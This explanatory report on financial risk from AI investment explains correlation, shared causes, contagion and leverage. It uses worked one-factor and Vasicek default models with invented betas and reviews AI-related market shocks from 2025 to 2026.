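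The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that markets could fall if the speed or form of AI adoption disappoints, and that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand there is. According to the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), investors' expectations of AI earnings have swung repeatedly since July, but losses in one market have so far had only limited effects on others. Neither report puts a new figure on the risk.

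Most of these exercises start with lower share prices, lower investment or a loss of confidence and calculate the economic damage, without modeling why AI disappointed. The IMF's latest scenario comes closest to doing so, since it starts with weak productivity gains or profits, but these two causes would have very different effects. If agents can't do the work, employers don't get the productivity gains they hoped for. AI companies could also earn little because competition drives the price of capable agents close to cost, but in that case the rest of the economy gets cheap labor.

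The IMF also considers a case in which AI performs as promised but chip makers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers for a while, though the productivity gains eventually arrive. Heavily indebted neoclouds could struggle in this case too, even as chip makers sell everything they can produce.

Whether software companies gain at all could depend on why AI shares fell. Fewer customers would replace their software if shares fell because agents were too unreliable, but many more would if shares fell because capable agents had become very cheap.

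## How far the losses would move together

An investor who owns shares in a chip maker and has also lent money to a neocloud has spread the risk less than it might seem. If demand for AI computing fell, the chip maker would lose orders and the neocloud would lose rental income, so both investments would probably lose value at about the same time. Claim 4 is that this would happen across a great many holdings. Whether it would happen depends on why investments move together, and some of the reasons are much easier to guard against than others.

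### Correlation, shared causes and contagion

Correlation measures how closely two investments have moved together. It runs from −1, when they always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move in step. A correlation of 0 means they have no consistent relation. It is calculated from past prices and doesn't show why those prices moved.

Losses can move together because they share a cause. If companies buy less AI computing, NVIDIA sells fewer processors and Micron sells less memory, even though neither owes the other anything. Losses can also spread by contagion, in which one company's failure harms another that would otherwise have been fine. If OpenAI lost its customers to Google and couldn't pay its supplier SB Energy, SB Energy would be in trouble even if the world used more AI than ever.

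Suppose a bank lends to ten data centers, and each data center's tenant has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all ten loans go bad in the same year is practically zero if the tenants are unrelated, but 2% if all ten buildings have the same tenant. The bank should expect an average of 0.2 bad loans a year in both cases, so the average doesn't measure the risk of all ten going bad together.

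Guarantees move some of these losses to stronger companies. Debt, guarantees and leases not yet begun for AI infrastructure may exceed $3 trillion, according to Now Finance's *聯儲局調查*, a report on the US Federal Reserve's November review of financial stability. The Federal Reserve says large companies could absorb losses that would otherwise spread, but could also lose far more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

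Borrowed money can spread losses between investments that have nothing else in common. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and $300 million of loans, and invests half the total in AI shares and half in the bonds of unrelated companies. If the AI shares fall by 20%, the fund loses $40 million. It now has $60 million of its own money and $360 million of investments. If its lenders allow at most three dollars of debt for each dollar of its own, it can hold only $240 million of investments and has to sell $120 million. It may well sell the bonds, because they still fetch a good price, and selling them lowers their price for everyone else who owns them.

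Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Federal Reserve's data begin in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). Tobias Adrian of the IMF warns that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors" (quoted in ChannelNews, *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*).

### A model with one common factor

Economists often model a shared cause by splitting each investment's return into two parts:

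return = beta × factor + own noise

The factor here is how far demand for AI exceeds or falls short of what investors expected. Beta is the investment's sensitivity to that surprise, and it can be negative. Own noise is whatever affects only one company, such as a lawsuit or a popular new product.

Suppose that the factor and each company's own noise both have a standard deviation of 20%, which means that each stays within 20 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. With invented betas for four companies, the model gives:

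| Company | Beta | Standard deviation of return | Correlation with the chip maker | Average return if the factor falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 1.5 | 36% | – | −45% |
| Neocloud | 2 | 45% | 0.74 | −60% |
| Hyperscaler | 0.3 | 21% | 0.24 | −9% |
| Threatened software company | −0.5 | 22% | −0.37 | +15% |

The correlation of 0.74 is the product of the two betas and the variance of the factor, 1.5 × 2 × 0.2² = 0.12, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, 0.36 × 0.45. The hyperscaler would lose 9% on average in a bad year, even though its correlation is only 0.24. That correlation is low because the hyperscaler's own noise obscures most of the factor's effect in an ordinary year.

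In the model, an investor gains little by buying more companies of the same kind. One company with a beta of 1 has a standard deviation of 28%, an equal mix of four has 22%, and an equal mix of 100 has 20.1%. Adding companies averages out the noise but not the factor, so the standard deviation never falls below 20%.

A share with a negative beta reduces risk more. If an investor put a quarter of the money into the chip maker and three quarters into the software company, the average beta would be zero and the standard deviation would drop to about 16% with only two shares.

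### When many loans default in the same year

A share can rise or fall by any amount, but a lender mostly cares about whether the borrower pays. The mathematician Oldřich Vasicek worked out what a common factor means for a large collection of similar loans. Each borrower's assets rise or fall partly with the factor and partly for reasons of its own, and the borrower defaults if they fall below a threshold. The share of loans that default in a 1-in-100 bad year is

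Φ( (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) + 2.33 √ρ) / √(1 − ρ) )

where p is the average default rate and ρ is the asset correlation, the correlation between any two borrowers' assets. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value, Φ<sup>−1</sup> does the reverse, and 2.33 marks the worst 1% of outcomes for the factor.

If p is 2%, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is −2.05. At an asset correlation of 0.5, the expression in the outer brackets is (−2.05 + 1.64) / 0.71, or −0.58. About 28% of a bell curve lies below that value.

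| Asset correlation | Defaults in a typical (median) year | Defaults in a 1-in-100 bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 28% |

The average default rate is 2% in every row. Suppose a lender loses 40% of each loan that defaults and can absorb total losses of 10%. In the bad year it would lose 3% at a correlation of 0.1 and survive, but at 0.5 it would lose 11% and fail.

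Strongly correlated loans also look safer in most years. A lender with 1,000 loans would see about two defaults in a typical year at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 15 at 0.1. A few years with hardly any defaults among neoclouds would therefore be poor evidence that lending to them is safe.

Too few AI loans have defaulted for anyone to estimate their asset correlation. International bank rules use a version of this formula with correlations of 0.12 to 0.24 for ordinary corporate loans. Neoclouds rent out similar chips to many of the same customers, so their asset correlation is probably higher. In the share-price model above, the shares of two neoclouds, each with a beta of 2, would have a correlation of 0.8. If neoclouds' assets were that correlated, more than half of neoclouds would default in the bad year.

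The formula also leaves out some ways losses could grow. If failed neoclouds' chips flooded the market, a lender might lose 70% on each default instead of 40%, which would raise the 11% loss to 20%. The formula assumes many small loans, while AI lenders often have a few very large ones.

### Four shocks with different causes

Since early 2025, AI-related shares have had at least four shocks, each with a different main cause.

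On January 27, 2025, NVIDIA's shares fell about 17% after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a much lower cost. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, not that AI would be less capable than they had hoped. Shares in Meta, which buys chips, rose about 2%. The fear proved wrong, and NVIDIA's shares reached a new record that June.

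In early 2026, investors sold software shares because they thought AI was becoming too capable, while some chip makers stayed highly valued. A capability shortfall should roughly reverse this pattern, so the episode supports giving threatened software companies a negative beta. It doesn't establish that their shares would rise if AI disappointed, because investors' fear of disruption might fade more slowly than it grew.

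On September 14, 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower AI development, investors had to consider how a slowdown would affect profits. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that NVIDIA was down more than 3% that morning, AMD, Intel and Marvell were down 5% to 6%, and an index of chip companies had lost almost 6%. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, but Amazon was down 1.6%.

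Much of this split lasted until the close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that technology shares lost 1.67% and communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, gained 2.79%, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.48%.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks a slowdown would hurt the sellers of infrastructure far more than the hyperscalers, which would stop building and "just digest what they have". Luria compares this with Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses and kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged. But Luria doubted that any slowdown had begun, because no developer had announced a halt to training.

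Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doesn't expect spending to fall. He argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up, and Chinese developers would carry on.

Alphabet's and Meta's gains fit both views, since both companies spend heavily and both have models that could catch up. The fall in chip shares fits Luria's view better, because if Ives were right, chip makers would sell about as much as before. Amazon's fall doesn't fit Luria's view very well, since Amazon is one of the biggest spenders. Its shares may have fallen because it relies on Anthropic as a customer and owns part of it.

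Part of the fall in the chip companies' shares may have had little to do with Amodei's essay. Oil was above $100 a barrel that day because of the conflict in the Middle East, the yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at 88%. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) reported that shares recovered some of their losses when oil prices eased.

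The shock of late October was about spending. On October 29, Alphabet fell 12.6%, its worst day in more than 20 years of trading, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). It had spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, $9.1 billion more than the $42.3 billion it brought in from operations. Advertising revenue also missed forecasts, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports earnings of $2.12 a share, about 30% less than expected.

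EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue grew 103% in a year, so demand for AI computing was evidently not the problem. The losses didn't spread far that day. Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose, and KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, gained 5.5% after reporting good profits. Ma reports that some people on Wall Street thought investors were separating AI's winners from its losers, not giving up on AI.

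### Why none of these days shows what a shortfall would do

A capability shortfall would leave both AI use and data center construction below what investors expect. Investors were reacting to something else in these four shocks, so prices may move differently in a shortfall.

To see why this matters, replace the single factor with two, one for the use of AI and one for spending on construction. Suppose a chip maker has a beta of 0.3 to use and 1.2 to construction. A hyperscaler has a beta of 0.8 to use, because it rents out computers, and −0.3 to construction, because it pays the bill. Leaving out own noise, these invented betas give:

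| News | Use of AI | Construction | Chip maker | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers agree to slow down | As expected | −20% | −24% | +6% |
| Hyperscalers spend more than planned | As expected | +20% | +24% | −6% |
| Agents disappoint | −20% | −20% | −30% | −10% |

The first row resembles September 14, and the second resembles October 29. In both, the two companies move in opposite directions, and an investor who owned both would feel well protected. In the third row, they fall together. The investor could have watched prices for a year without learning what would happen if agents disappointed, because little had happened to show how sensitive the two companies were to that.

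Alphabet's shares have traded as if its investors dislike spending. They also fell roughly 7% in one session in July after the company raised its spending plans, according to Kiplinger's *4 Risks Threatening the AI Boom*. Three days are a small sample, and the October fall had other causes too, but these moves suggest that a single AI beta for all hyperscalers would be a poor guide to how their shares would move.

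### How a boom distorts correlations

Even when the cause is the same, a correlation measured in good times can be much too low for bad ones. In the one-factor model, keep the chip maker's and the neocloud's betas and own noise as they were, and change only how much the factor moves:

| Standard deviation of the factor | Correlation between chip maker and neocloud |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.74 |
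| 40% | 0.92 |

An analyst might conclude in a calm period that the two companies have little to do with each other, and in a turbulent one that they are almost the same investment, even though neither business had changed. Bigger news about a shared cause is enough to make correlations jump during a crash, so the jump isn't proof of contagion.

A boom can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making losses look more closely linked than they are. If investors buy everything connected with AI, chip makers and software companies may rise together for years, even though one is a threat to the other.

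A company's beta also rises as it borrows. If a company has $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of debt, a 10% fall in the value of its assets reduces shareholders' equity from $90 billion to $80 billion, or 11%. With $50 billion of debt, the same fall costs shareholders 20%. Hyperscalers owe far more than they did two years ago, so betas calculated from their past share prices are probably too low.

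Private loans and buildings aren't traded every day, so fund managers estimate their value, often once a quarter. If a manager recognizes only a third of a 30% fall in the first quarter, the fund reports a 10% loss when listed companies in the same business have already fallen by 30%. The fund then looks like a good way to spread risk, mainly because its reported price is out of date.

### Whether it has all become one bet

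Some investors worry that shares, bonds, private credit and infrastructure now all depend on demand for computing, so a pension fund that holds some of each has in effect made one large bet. The evidence is strongest for US shares. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the ECB describing "extreme market concentration" in US technology and AI-related companies. The Bank of England classes about half of the S&P 500 by value as AI companies, so people who buy a fund that tracks the index put about half their money into AI, often without having decided to.

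European savers have much the same exposure. Euro area investment funds, insurers and similar institutions held €17 trillion of securities at the end of 2025, up from about €11 trillion in early 2018, according to an analysis republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. A growing part of that is in US shares, mostly because technology shares have risen so much.

Bonds are also becoming more dependent on AI, but the shift started much later. In 2026, borrowing for advanced computing made up about 31% of new bonds from US non-financial companies with good credit ratings, compared with less than 6% in 2023, according to 樊's account of the Federal Reserve's report. AI's share of all existing bonds changes more slowly. The business school IESE cites an estimate that AI-related debt is about 15% of the US market for such bonds.

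The share is smaller still in Europe. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026), an article by ECB staff, finds that hyperscalers account for slightly over 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices, or around €40 billion. It describes the effect on investors' portfolios as "not substantial" so far. But hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the increase in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, with strong demand from pension funds and insurers. Funds that track bond indices will add to this demand, because the indices give more weight to companies with more debt.

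A hypothetical saver has $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund, $30,000 in US corporate bonds and $10,000 in cash. If AI shares fell by half and AI companies' bonds by 10%, the saver would lose $15,000 on the shares but only $450 on the bonds. This is because AI makes up half of the stock fund but only 15% of the bond fund, and a bond loses less than a share as long as the borrower can pay. If nervous lenders then demanded one more percentage point of interest from every company, the whole bond fund might lose 7%, or $2,100, which is more than four times the loss from the AI bonds.

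Bond investors have so far distinguished between hyperscalers and other companies. Duquerroy and colleagues found that the extra interest on hyperscalers' euro bonds rose when these companies announced more spending or borrowing, while it stayed stable for other companies. If investors treated all corporate bonds as one bet on AI, the extra interest on other companies' bonds should have risen too.

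However, the links may be getting stronger. A study in the ECB's November review finds that hyperscalers' growing weight in euro corporate credit ties its price more closely to US share prices. It also finds early signs that insurers and pension funds hold slightly more than their share of hyperscalers' bonds. The study warns of a mismatch, because these investors have obligations that last decades, while the borrowers are buying equipment that loses its value quickly.

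### What pension funds and insurers could lose

The ECB's most detailed estimate of losses at such institutions comes from an exercise it published in May 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the exercise simulated a severe shock to private credit in three stages. Investors lose money first on private loans, then on loans to software companies in related debt markets, and finally from a wider fall in share and bond prices.

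Asia Business Daily reports that pension funds would lose 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers about 4%, while banks would lose at most 1.3% of their capital. A bank's capital is much smaller than its assets, so the gap is even wider than it looks. If a bank's capital is worth 6% of its assets, a loss of 1.3% of capital is less than 0.1% of assets. Banks would lose less because they have lent relatively little to private credit funds and are first in line for repayment.

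Euro area insurers have about €211 billion in private credit, according to Private Equity Wire's *ECB says no systemic private credit risk*. Direct losses on private loans were limited, but the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* quotes the ECB's warning that "broader spillovers would be larger". A fund that sold all its private loans would therefore still face most of the danger through its ordinary shares and bonds.

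The exercise doesn't test a capability shortfall. Software companies might struggle to repay their loans if AI replaces their products, and a shortfall would make that less likely. A private credit fund that lends to both software companies and data centers is therefore partly protected against news about what AI can do, because good news for one group of borrowers is often bad news for the other. This mix doesn't protect the fund if investors lose confidence in private credit as a whole. Some investors in the United States already want to withdraw. 樊 reports that funds which lend to smaller companies have been limiting withdrawals, and investors who can't withdraw from one fund may have to sell something else.

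Pension funds and life insurers don't need all their money back at short notice. If a data center falls in value, they can keep it and collect the rent, whereas a hedge fund with nervous lenders may have to sell. This makes contagion less likely, but pension funds and insurers are still exposed to the shared cause of the losses. If the rent never arrives, they lose money however long they can wait.

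In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, judge the risks to financial stability to be moderate, although they also find that share prices have run far ahead of what debt markets imply. The ECB says that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but that losses could reach them through their close links with funds and insurers.

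The claim that everything has become one bet is therefore too strong as of December 2026. It fits an index of US shares quite well and a new data-center loan almost perfectly, but most existing corporate bonds still depend on things other than AI. If AI companies keep supplying nearly a third of new US corporate bonds, the claim will become more accurate each year as old bonds mature.

### What spreads the risk and what only seems to

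Many holdings that look different on a statement depend on the same customers. An investor might own a chip maker's shares, a neocloud's bonds and part of a fund that leases buildings to data center operators, which a broker would list as technology, credit and property. All three depend on companies continuing to pay for AI computing. Buying shares in several countries can have the same weakness, because South Korea's largest companies make memory for the same data centers that American investors fund.

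An index fund that gives every company equal weight is less dependent on AI than one that weights companies by market value. If 50 of the 500 companies in an index were AI companies and made up half of its value, a 50% fall in their shares would take 25% off the market-weighted fund but only 5% off the equal-weight fund. The other 450 companies might also fall, which would add to the losses of both funds.

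Software shares protect an investor only while their beta stays negative. The earlier mix of one quarter chip maker and three quarters software company had an average beta of zero. If a panic turned the software company's beta from −0.5 to 0.5, the mix would have a beta of 0.75, and an investor holding it would lose about 22% instead of nothing when the factor fell 30%.

Health-care companies depend less on demand for computing. Health shares rose 1.35% on September 14, and the drug makers Eli Lilly and Merck gained 6.6% and 3.8% on the October day when Alphabet had its record fall. Two days are weak evidence, and good results may explain the October gains.

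Government bonds are the traditional protection, since central banks usually cut interest rates in a recession, which makes existing bonds more valuable. They may work less well if inflation is high or investors worry about government debt. On October 29 the yield on 10-year US bonds fell from 5.05% to 4.94%, so their prices rose as Alphabet's shares sank. But on September 14 long-term yields rose, and investors lost money on both chip shares and long-term government bonds. Short-term government debt avoids most of that problem, because an investor gets the full amount back within a few months, whatever happens to long-term rates.
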